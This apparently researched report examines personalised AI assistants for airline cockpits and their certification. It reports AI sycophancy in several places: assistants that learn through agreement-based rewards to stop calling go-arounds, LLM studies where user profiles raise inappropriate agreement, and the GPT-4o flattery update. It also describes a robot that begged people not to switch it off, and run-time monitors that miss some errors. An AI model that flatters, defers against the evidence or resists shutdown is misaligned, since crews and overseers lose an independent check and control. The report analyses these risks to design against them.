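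Friendship can also make it harder to switch a machine off. The New Daily describes a 2018 study in which a robot told people that it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to turn it off. Many hesitated or refused, although the researchers had told them to do it. The participants weren't pilots, and training might well overcome such reluctance, but a crew with a malfunctioning assistant shouldn't have to overcome it. CIMON's project manager seems to have understood this before the launch. In KQED's *Robot with artificial intelligence about to invade space*, he called the robot "a friendly guy" and added that it had a "hard power-off button".

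## What happens when the pilot is wrong and the assistant has learned to agree?

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Under US guidance summarised in *AeroCopilotBench*, one pilot (the "pilot flying") controls the flight path, while the other (the "pilot monitoring") watches the aircraft's systems and calls out deviations. Crew resource management makes speaking up a duty, even when a first officer must correct a far more experienced captain. An assistant that has learned to agree with its pilot can't perform this duty.

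### A go-around call that changed nothing

On the evening of 7 August 2020, an Air India Express Boeing 737 made a second attempt to land at Kozhikode in India. It touched down far along the hilltop runway, ran off the end and slid down the slope. The crash killed 21 people, including both pilots, and seriously injured 76, according to *Accident to M/s Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXH at Kozhikode*, a paper that India presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

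The *Final Investigation Report* on the Kozhikode air crash by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, as quoted by The Quint, gives the probable cause as the pilot flying continuing an unstable approach and landing halfway down the runway "in spite of 'Go Around' call" by the pilot monitoring. The inquiry also faulted the first officer, who was monitoring, for not taking the controls and going around himself, according to 100knots' *The final report out on the Kozhikode air crash*.

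The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours and the first officer fewer than 2,000. FlightGlobal reports that the captain felt pressure to land at Kozhikode because the airline had rostered him at the last minute for another flight the next day and had too few captains there. According to findings quoted by Aviation A2Z, the first officer was "meek and unassertive" and didn't offer the necessary corrections while the crew planned and flew the second approach. He did object, but late, and he didn't act on his objection.

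An AI assistant may be better placed than a human copilot to challenge a senior captain because it has no career to protect, but it loses this advantage if its designers reward it for agreeing.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a crew has two options, such as continuing or going around, and only one is right. The pilot and the assistant each choose correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In 100 such decisions, both will be right in 81, both will be wrong in one, and they will disagree in 18. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

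(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.8%

If the assistant always agrees, the chance stays at 90%, because its answer adds no information to the pilot's. An assistant that has learned some of the pilot's habits falls between these two cases. In the table, it is assumed to copy the pilot in a certain share of decisions and judge the rest independently.

| Share of decisions copied | How often the two agree | Chance of being right when they agree | Pilot errors challenged, out of 10 |
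|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98.8% | 9 |
| One in five | 86% | 96.7% | 7.2 |
| Half | 91% | 94.0% | 4.5 |
| All | 100% | 90.0% | 0 |

As an assistant learns to agree with its pilot, it agrees more often, but its agreement becomes weaker evidence that the pilot is right. A manufacturer that judged the assistant by how often pilots accepted its advice would prefer a version that never catches their errors. The pilot can't easily tell that version from one that does, because agreement looks the same whether the assistant has assessed the situation or copied the pilot's answer.

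In this example the pilot is right in nine of the 18 disputes and the assistant in the other nine, so a dispute alone doesn't show who is right. A pilot who always sticks to the original choice will still be right only 90% of the time. The pilot benefits by treating a dispute as a reason to check. If rechecking the instruments or the procedure settles four in five disputes correctly, the crew will be right about 95% of the time.

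To be independent of the pilot, an assistant also needs separate information. In August 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 hit a hill near Resolute in Arctic Canada, killing 12 of the 15 people aboard. Canadian Aviator's *Cockpit Confusion Preceded First Air Crash* reports that compasses that were off by 17 degrees and a wrongly set autopilot had confused the crew, and that the first officer twice suggested abandoning the landing. An assistant that took its heading from those compasses could have made the same error as the captain, even if it had learned nothing from him.

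However, Aviation Week's *Unstable Approach, CRM Factors In 2011 First Air Crash* notes that the landing guidance system showed the aircraft far to the right of its course, and that the airline's rules required a go-around in that situation. An assistant that compared the two sources would have had reason to object.

### How an unsafe habit becomes a preference

Airlines require an approach to be stable, which broadly means that the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a set height. If it isn't, the crew should go around, but crews seldom do. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, 10,000 approaches would include about 400 unstable ones, and crews would go around in about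 12 of them.

Suppose an assistant recommends either continuing or going around, and receives +1 when the pilot does what it recommended and -1 when the pilot does the opposite. If pilots continue 97% of unstable approaches, recommending that they continue earns 0.94 on average, and recommending a go-around earns -0.94. With the learning rule from the sensor-alert example, the assistant would soon stop recommending go-arounds. It would then match pilots' decisions on 97% of unstable approaches, which would look excellent in a test of how well it had learned.

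Learning from one pilot wouldn't help. A pilot who flew 400 approaches a year would have about 16 unstable ones and go around from one of them about once every two years. At these average rates, there is a 61% chance that the assistant would see no such go-around in a year.

An assistant rewarded for safe landings instead of agreement could still learn to agree with a pilot who is wrong, because most unstable approaches end without damage. The pilot James Albright lists four accidents in which someone called for a go-around and the crew didn't make one. He thinks captains who ignore such calls usually get away with it. Their records would therefore contain many apparent successes.

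An assistant that warns about unusual behaviour could even discourage the right decision. If a system like the Cognitive Shadow had learned from a captain who nearly always continued the approach, it would issue a warning on the rare occasion when the captain decided to go around.

The pilots might be right and the criteria too strict. If crews continue 97% of unstable approaches and nearly all land safely, an assistant that learns from them may have learned sensible judgement. The evidence on the criteria is mixed. Aviation Week's *Checklist* cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway), which found that deciding to go around could have prevented 83% of them. But just over half followed a fully stable approach and became unstable only during the landing. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, launched in 2011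 to find out why compliance is so poor, also cautions that going around has risks.

These are good reasons for an airline to review its criteria, but not for an assistant to relax them separately for each captain, because a captain's record can't show which continued approaches nearly ended badly.

### Language models that agree too readily

The go-around example involves simple choices and rewards. Language models can also learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

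OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and these resemble a pilot's acceptance or rejection of an alert. In both cases, people may reward an answer they like before finding out whether it was right.

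That update changed the model for everyone. Researchers have since tested whether information about one user makes a model agree with that user more. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the asker to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

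A short memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Some of the increase may not have come from information about the user, because unrelated conversations also made Gemini and Llama more agreeable. The scenarios concerned manners and relationships, where there is no instrument reading to check an answer against.

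In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in a larger test. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, designing each message to draw out unwarranted agreement. They gave the messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and varied the material placed before each message. Agreeing with a valid claim didn't count against a model.

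| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then long technical text | +2.4 |
| A long conversation containing personal material, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long technical text alone | -1.5 |

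The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Because the users were synthetic and the messages were written to elicit inappropriate agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they would agree wrongly in normal use.

The profile had about the same effect on high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.9), so a maker can't assume that a model will become more independent when the consequences are serious. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. If this carried over to the cockpit, an assistant would challenge captains who seemed closed to disagreement less often, even though they need it most.

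Training a model on well-meant values can also contribute to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small model with 20 such sets of rules and with their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the original rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one, but it is consistent with the experiments in which warmer models made more errors.

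### Memories that crowd out evidence

Longer-lasting memory creates further problems because something the pilot said weeks ago can influence an answer today. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory of the user, but between 56% and 63% with a memory system. The share of answers that followed the user's remembered views instead of the facts rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%.

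Accuracy depended heavily on the design of the memory when a stored preference conflicted with verified evidence. DeepSeek was right in 60% of these cases when it could read the whole past conversation and in 84% when software fetched the relevant passages. With a product called SuperMemory, it was right less than 1% of the time. In tests with the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, SuperMemory usually failed to retrieve what was needed to answer. A cockpit assistant with a similar fault might retrieve the captain's preference for an airport but not the notice that its runway has closed.

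*OP-Bench* (2026) also includes errors in which a model confirms a memory it doesn't have. A captain might say, "You already checked the closure notices, didn't you?" An assistant that said yes without having checked them would confirm the captain's mistaken belief.

None of these studies tested a cockpit system, and there seem to be no published tests of how a certified assistant responds to a mistaken pilot. *AeroCopilotBench* comes closest to a cockpit setting, because its models act as the monitoring pilot in simulated emergencies. But the pilot flying gives one instruction at the start and then doesn't intervene, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the models would disagree with a pilot.

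### When the assistant is the one who is wrong

Pilots can also agree too readily with the assistant. In the earlier example, a pilot who always followed the assistant would be right 90% of the time, the same as if the assistant always followed the pilot. Hentati and colleagues suspected that pilots agreed too readily in their rerouting mock-up, where an error would be hard to see because a poor route can look as reasonable as a good one.

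Language models can make such errors more convincing by giving reasons for them. *AeroCopilotBench* tested 12 models without giving them the text of the emergency procedures, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, completed 72.6% of its runs fully and without breaking a safety rule. *AeroCopilotBench* also examined 557 failed runs by four of the models and found that in 39% the model had given a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. DeepSeek-v4-pro, for instance, left a standby battery off after an electrical fire because it believed the fire procedure required this.

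Several models gave the same wrong reasons, mostly in four kinds of emergency. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of the tasks involving these emergencies, compared with 80% of control tasks. An airline might therefore gain little by having a second language model check the first. The two could agree because they had learned the same general rule, which was wrong for the aircraft being flown.

These errors give pilots a reason to challenge the assistant, but pilots will stop paying attention to it if it challenges them too often. Suppose it detects 95% of unstable approaches and wrongly objects to 5% of stable ones. In 1,000 approaches, 40 of them unstable, it would object correctly to 38 and wrongly to 48, so more than half of its objections would be wrong. Reducing the false objections to 1% of stable approaches would make about 80% of its objections correct.

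The best argument for letting an assistant agree on small matters is that if it disputes the captain's choice between two equally safe airports, the captain may listen less carefully when it objects to something dangerous. But even a perfectly accurate assistant would have nearly all of its go-around calls ignored if crews kept continuing 97% of unstable approaches. The airline would have to change what crews do after the call. The assistant could help by pointing out excess speed or height while the pilot can still correct it, as the first officer at Kozhikode should have done.

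### Keeping the second opinion independent

One remedy is to let the assistant learn a pilot's style but not the pilot's safety criteria, so that it calls an approach unstable at the same airspeed for everyone. People don't always stand by their past choices anyway, as the controllers showed.

The boundary has to be built into the software's structure. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memories only when appropriate. When the model had the whole past conversation available, the instruction improved its answers by 31.6 points in cases where memory conflicted with evidence. But across the setups tested, the instruction also worsened its use of valid preferences by 13 to 21 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems may need to withhold profiles when a task calls for correction. In an aircraft where a separate module makes the decisions, that module could work without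 access to the profile.

The assistant should also judge a decision against the procedures instead of the pilot's history. *AeroCopilotBench* evaluates models this way. It derives its rules from the aircraft's handbook and applies them to every action, so a violation still counts even if the model later corrects it. Written criteria work well for approaches, where software can measure speed and height, but less well for diversions, where the procedures may rule out some airports without ranking the rest. For a diversion, the assistant could enforce the limits and describe its ranking of the remaining airports as an opinion.

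An assistant's response to such opinions can depend on when it receives them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more often with users who stated their view in the original question than with those who objected after the model had answered. An assistant should therefore work out and store its recommendation before the captain states a choice, and change it only in response to new information. Otherwise the captain could change the recommendation just by repeating the question, since models often abandon correct answers when a user asks, "Are you sure?" Xiang and colleagues found that adding this question made DeepSeek's results worse on average with every memory setup they tried.

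This keeps the assistant's judgment independent, but a captain who sees the recommendation before forming a view may adopt it. Cocchioni and colleagues advise making suggestions before the user decides, which may help acceptance but makes it harder to get a truly independent second opinion. When there is time, the captain could choose an airport first and then reveal the assistant's stored choice. During an approach there isn't time for this, so the assistant should object as soon as the aircraft breaks a criterion.

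Makers need to test their assistants with pilots who are wrong. A captain following a script could confidently choose a closed runway, misread a fuel figure or continue an unstable approach. Testers would run each case with and without the captain's profile, and with both captains who welcome correction and captains who resent it. They would count how many errors the assistant challenged. They would also count how often it objected to a sound decision, because an assistant that objected to everything would catch every error.

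Such tests need many runs. If an assistant missed 10% of the captain's errors without a profile and 17% with one, testers would need roughly 370 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can do this overnight with scripted captains, but scripted runs can't show how a real crew would respond to the challenge. The Kozhikode investigators recommended simulator training in which the captain doesn't respond and the first officer has to take over and go around. A similar exercise with an assistant could show whether it repeats an ignored warning and whether the warning helps the first officer to act.

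## Can a personalised assistant be certified?

An aviation authority has to approve an assistant before an airline can rely on it in flight. Authorities look for a statement of what the equipment should do, evidence that it does so, and control of every later change. Personalisation makes all three harder, because the assistant's behaviour depends on a profile that may not have existed when the authority approved it.

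### From a stated purpose to an approved version

A company seeking approval for an assistant that ranks diversion airports first states the assistant's intended function and limits. For example, it might state that the assistant ranks airports for an A320 crew using current fuel, weather and runway data, and never lists a runway that is too short. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA suggests also asking what the system should not be used for.

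The company then breaks this statement into detailed requirements and shows that the software meets each one. It also records every component of the approved version. Anyone who wants to change a component must first work out which evidence the change would invalidate.

The amount of evidence needed for certification depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

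Machine learning complicates certification because a model derives its rules from data. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance". Applicants would show that their training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the model performs well on data that weren't used to train it. They would release only versions that they had tested and the authority had approved.

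Configured settings fit this process well. The company lists the permitted values and supplies evidence that covers them all. When a captain switches from long messages to short ones, the software stays the same, and the authority has already seen the evidence for short messages.

If the assistant keeps learning in service (online learning), the evidence used to certify it soon goes out of date. Suppose an airline has 3,000 pilots who each make 300 flights a year, and the assistant updates a pilot's model after every flight. That produces 900,000 new models a year, none of which the authority has seen. In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US regulator, the FAA, also separates systems that have finished learning from those that are still learning.

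Designers could combine the two methods by letting the assistant learn which approved settings a pilot prefers, without letting it create new ones. The assistant would then only switch between behaviours for which the company already has evidence. The company would still have to show that the switching is safe, for instance that a setting can't change halfway through an approach.

### 59,049 versions of one assistant

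Even a fixed menu of settings produces a great many combinations. Ten settings with three values each give:

3^10 = 59,049 configurations

If the company tested each configuration in 200 one-minute simulated situations, it would need about 11.8 million runs. These would take one computer more than 22 years, or a hundred computers 82 days. The company could do this only with scripted pilots, not real ones. An eleventh setting would triple the work. If two pilots on one flight deck each had a profile, there would be almost 3.5 billion combinations.

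Pairwise testing takes far less work. It assumes that most faults come from a single setting or from two that interact. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Each profile covers 45 of them, so the company needs at least nine profiles, and about 15 well-chosen ones are enough. Testing 15 profiles in 200 situations each takes 3,000 runs.

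However, any three settings have 27 combinations of values, so fifteen profiles miss at least 12 of them. Suppose one setting delays minor alerts, another holds back speech while a pilot is on the radio, and another replaces text messages with spoken ones. Any two of these might be harmless together, but with all three, a pilot in a long radio exchange would get the alert very late and have nothing to read in the meantime. This fault would affect 2,187 of the 59,049 profiles, and pairwise testing could miss all of them.

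The company could instead prove that one limit holds for every profile. Suppose the assistant must warn the crew within ten seconds of predicting that they will land with less than the minimum fuel. If the part of the software that gives this warning never reads the profile, no profile setting can affect the warning, so evidence from one profile applies to all of them.

If some settings do affect the warning, the company can add up their worst-case delays. Suppose three settings can delay it by at most 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and nothing else delays it. The total delay can't exceed 9 seconds, whatever the combination of settings. The same reasoning works for a learned preference that can take any value within a range, even though the number of possible profiles is infinite.

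| Method | Work in this example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test every profile | 11.8 million runs | Faults in situations outside the 200 |
| Test every pair of values | 3,000 runs | Faults that need three or more settings |
| Prove one limit | One proof, plus tests of the part that enforces the limit | Anything the limit doesn't mention |

A proof that the warning arrives in time doesn't show that pilots will understand it. The proof also depends on its assumptions, as Ganeriwala and colleagues found when they let the pilot in their formal model stop answering. A company would probably do best to prove limits for the most dangerous failures and use pairwise testing for the rest.

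### Stopping a bad output in flight

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the assistant's outputs during the flight and blocks or replaces any that fall outside approved bounds. In the diversion assistant, it might recalculate the fuel on arrival and the runway length needed. If a learned preference ranked an airport with too short a runway first, the monitor would remove that airport or restore the standard ranking. The company could then concentrate its strongest evidence on the monitor, which is small enough to test thoroughly.

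Under the monitoring objectives in EASA's 2024 paper, the system should check that its inputs are within the range it was designed for, its outputs are within set performance bounds, and its confidence is high enough. It should record the results, and pilots' training should cover how to respond to them. Whether the monitor also overrides the output is a separate design decision.

Suppose the assistant proposes an unusable airport once in 1,000 diversions, and the monitor catches 99% of these errors. Crews would then see one bad proposal in 100,000 diversions, but only if the assistant and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same faulty fuel gauge, the monitor will miss the resulting error.

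Spoken advice is much harder to monitor. A program can compare a runway length with a minimum, but a remark such as "You've landed there plenty of times" contains no value to check. Even if the airport meets every limit, the remark could lead a tired captain to choose it over a better one. A monitor that checks one sentence at a time would also miss the effect of repeated reassurance over a long flight.

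The monitor also has to act before the pilot hears the advice. Suppose the assistant begins to say, "You can land at Denver only if the runway is dry," and the monitor cuts it off after "Denver". The pilot has heard the permission but not the condition. Checking the whole sentence before the assistant speaks would prevent this but delay urgent messages.

When the assistant wrongly stays silent, the monitor has no output to check and would have to determine independently what the assistant should have output. It would be simpler to have the monitor give the most important warnings itself.

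### What EASA says about adapting to the user

EASA's concept paper, which is guidance and not law, includes an objective (EXP-14) that users should be able to choose how much detail explanations contain where customisation is available. The designer can set a default, the user can choose a level beforehand, or the system can adapt to the situation within "a predefined envelope set by design". The last option resembles an assistant that moves only between approved settings, although it adapts to the situation and not to the person.

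EASA also says the amount of detail in an explanation should take account of the user's expertise and trust in the system. An experienced user may need less explanation than a novice, and a user who trusts the system might accept less. But giving a trusting pilot less explanation could hide an error, which is also a risk with the similar MAHALO guideline.

The passage that comes closest to covering learned preferences is about how the assistant communicates. In it, EASA says the assistant should propose speech, a display or another channel "according to the perception of the pilot's preferences and expectations". Its example is an assistant that shows information on a screen while the pilot is talking to air traffic control. That would suit almost any pilot, so it doesn't show how an assistant should treat two pilots differently. The passage also doesn't cover how the assistant should learn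 a preference or what evidence would show that it had learned the right one.

EASA suggests that crews could receive information before a flight about how their airline has customised the system. Such a briefing could also cover the captain's profile.

### Which kinds of learning the rules cover

The 2024 paper gives the most detail on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It also gives a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D.

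Applied to the methods of personalisation, these limits give the following picture:

| Design | Kind of learning | Position under the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot chooses from fixed settings | None | Existing software methods apply |
| Model learns airport weights from recorded choices, then stays fixed | Supervised | Covered, up to level C |
| Model groups pilots by habit, then stays fixed | Unsupervised | Covered, at level D |
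| Agent learns when to warn from a pilot's acceptances and rejections | Reinforcement | Left for later |
| Language model talks with the pilot | Hybrid, in EASA's classification | Left for later |

The limits are a reason to separate critical functions from personalised ones. If a missed fuel warning would be serious enough for level B, the company couldn't yet use a learned model to give the warning. It could use conventional software for that and let a model learn only how to rank the airports that are safe to use.

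EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. According to the blog 120magl, the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If so, an assistant that kept learning in service could not be approved under these specifications, however small its changes.

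In June 2026, EASA added reinforcement learning to the proposed third issue of its concept paper. This could help a manufacturer that trains an agent with rewards in a simulator and then freezes it. Approving an agent that keeps learning from a captain's responses in flight is a different problem, because the agent changes after the authority has examined it.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew among those it intends to amend. These three could affect the design of a personalised assistant's software, the airline's procedures for handling pilot profiles and the training its pilots receive.

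None of this was final on 10 September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them or issue the second proposal. EASA also expects to refine its methods as a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE develops ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning.

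Makers can seek approval before the general rules are ready, through special conditions that EASA sets for particular projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. Such a system is a simpler case than a personalised assistant because it does not need information about who is flying.

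### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries, including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. It affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explained that, under what was then Article 81 of the draft Act, future aviation rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft would have to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The maker of a cockpit assistant should therefore meet those requirements mainly through aviation certification. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to express them in aviation terms.

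### Who may see a pilot's profile?

Besides display preferences, a pilot's profile may show which warnings they dismiss, how often they change their mind, and whether they become less careful late in a shift. An airline might want this information for training, but could also use it in promotion or disciplinary decisions.

EASA's 2024 paper requires makers to comply with data protection law, and suggests an impact assessment as one way to show that they have. Makers must also tell users if the system records personal data about them. The 2024 text doesn't settle whether a profile belongs to the pilot, the airline or the maker, because EASA left to the paper's third issue its guidance on who owns the data from a user's interactions with the system and who may use them.

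The paper describes three reasons to record what an AI system does. Airlines need the records to monitor flight safety, the maker to check that the system still behaves as expected, and accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. Each purpose requires different access to the records. An airline can learn that crews often dismiss a particular warning without knowing which captains do so, and the maker can also look for faults without identifying pilots.

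Removing pilots' names may not protect them, because a combination of settings can identify someone. If each of 3,000 pilots chose at random from the 59,049 possible profiles, about 95% would have a unique profile. Real choices would cluster around popular settings, so fewer profiles would be unique, but a pilot with unusual preferences would still be easy to recognise. Reporting each setting separately would reveal less than publishing whole profiles without names.

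Investigators need the exact profile that was active on the flight. EASA says recordings should be sufficient to reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user, and that an airborne system needs crash-resistant memory. If an assistant updated a profile after each flight and overwrote the old version, investigators couldn't tell why the assistant had stayed silent before an incident. The aircraft could record either the profile or a version number that matches a protected copy on the ground.

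EASA's paper discusses investigators' access to recordings only for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. It excludes judicial and internal investigations. Before letting an assistant learn from them, pilots would reasonably want to know whether a court or an employer could demand the same recordings. In an EASA survey cited by CAPA, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the AI scenarios, and data protection was among their concerns.

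Poor privacy could also make the assistant less accurate. If captains thought managers would see how many warnings they dismissed, they might accept useless ones to look careful. The assistant would then learn that they wanted more of these warnings. To prevent this, an airline could agree with its pilots' union that managers see only fleet-wide figures, that pilots can inspect and reset their own profiles, and that the protected copies are for safety investigators.

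### Are the rules too strict, or do they overlook personality?

Objective ET-02 in EASA's 2024 paper supports both complaints. It requires makers to ensure that a system "bears no risk of creating overreliance, attachment", addictive behaviour or manipulation. EASA adds that systems that could cause these effects are "not considered acceptable for the aviation domain".

Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, since any useful assistant could lead somebody to rely on it too much. In its more practical explanation, EASA distinguishes reliance from overreliance by whether the user can still oversee the system, and asks makers to test this. A maker could give pilots a faulty recommendation and see whether they notice. Even a good result could only show that the risk was low, so a requirement to keep the risk below a stated level would be clearer.

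The exclusion of online learning can also be challenged. In the cruise control study by Zhao and colleagues, most of the benefit of personalisation came from corrections made while driving. A maker could argue that software should be able to retest each new version automatically. For the airline with 900,000 updates a year, running 200 one-minute tests on each update would take about 340 computers running all year, which a large company could afford.

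Even good tests let some errors through. Suppose one update in 1,000 is harmful and the tests catch 99% of those. Nine of the 900 harmful updates each year would still reach pilots. Fixed limits could keep those nine from causing serious harm, so there is a reasonable case for allowing online learning in minor functions. EASA's first proposal may leave some room for trials of this. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal aims to encourage controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

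The complaint about personality is that EASA says much more about whether pilots and assistants understand each other than about how an assistant's character affects pilots. An assistant could meet all of EASA's objectives for spoken language and still flatter the captain. Those objectives require it to recognise misunderstandings, wait its turn and avoid interfering with other conversations, though it may interrupt for something more urgent. Users must also be able to turn off natural speech and communicate another way.

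EASA recognises that human-like conversation can mislead people about what a system can do, and warns of "erroneous optimistic confidence and premature enthusiasm". It requires the assistant to provide information about its capabilities and limitations. This should reduce false expectations, but a pilot who knows an assistant's limitations may still find it hard to reject advice from something that seems like a friend.

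ET-02 comes closest to regulating personality. EASA defines attachment as an emotional bond and distinguishes it from overreliance, which concerns trust and dependence. But its proposed test is whether users can oversee the system, and a pilot could pass while still being attached to the assistant. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, label the objective "Human attachment" and indicate that the part on overreliance will move to the human-factors requirements. Separating the two would make it easier to give attachment its own test.

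A regulator may not need a special rule for every personality. If a maker offers a warm personality and a blunt one, ordinary certification already requires evidence that the assistant performs its function with both. Changing a personality should also count as a change to the approved system, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. A maker could wrongly treat the new wording as cosmetic and not repeat the tests.

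Existing tests of function wouldn't measure a pilot's attachment to the assistant, but a maker could measure it in a simulator. Pilots would fly several sessions with either a friendly version or a plain one that gave the same advice. The assistant would then develop an obvious fault, and the instructor would tell the pilots to switch it off. If those with the friendly version took longer to switch it off or argued for keeping it on, the maker would have evidence that its personality was interfering with their control of the system.
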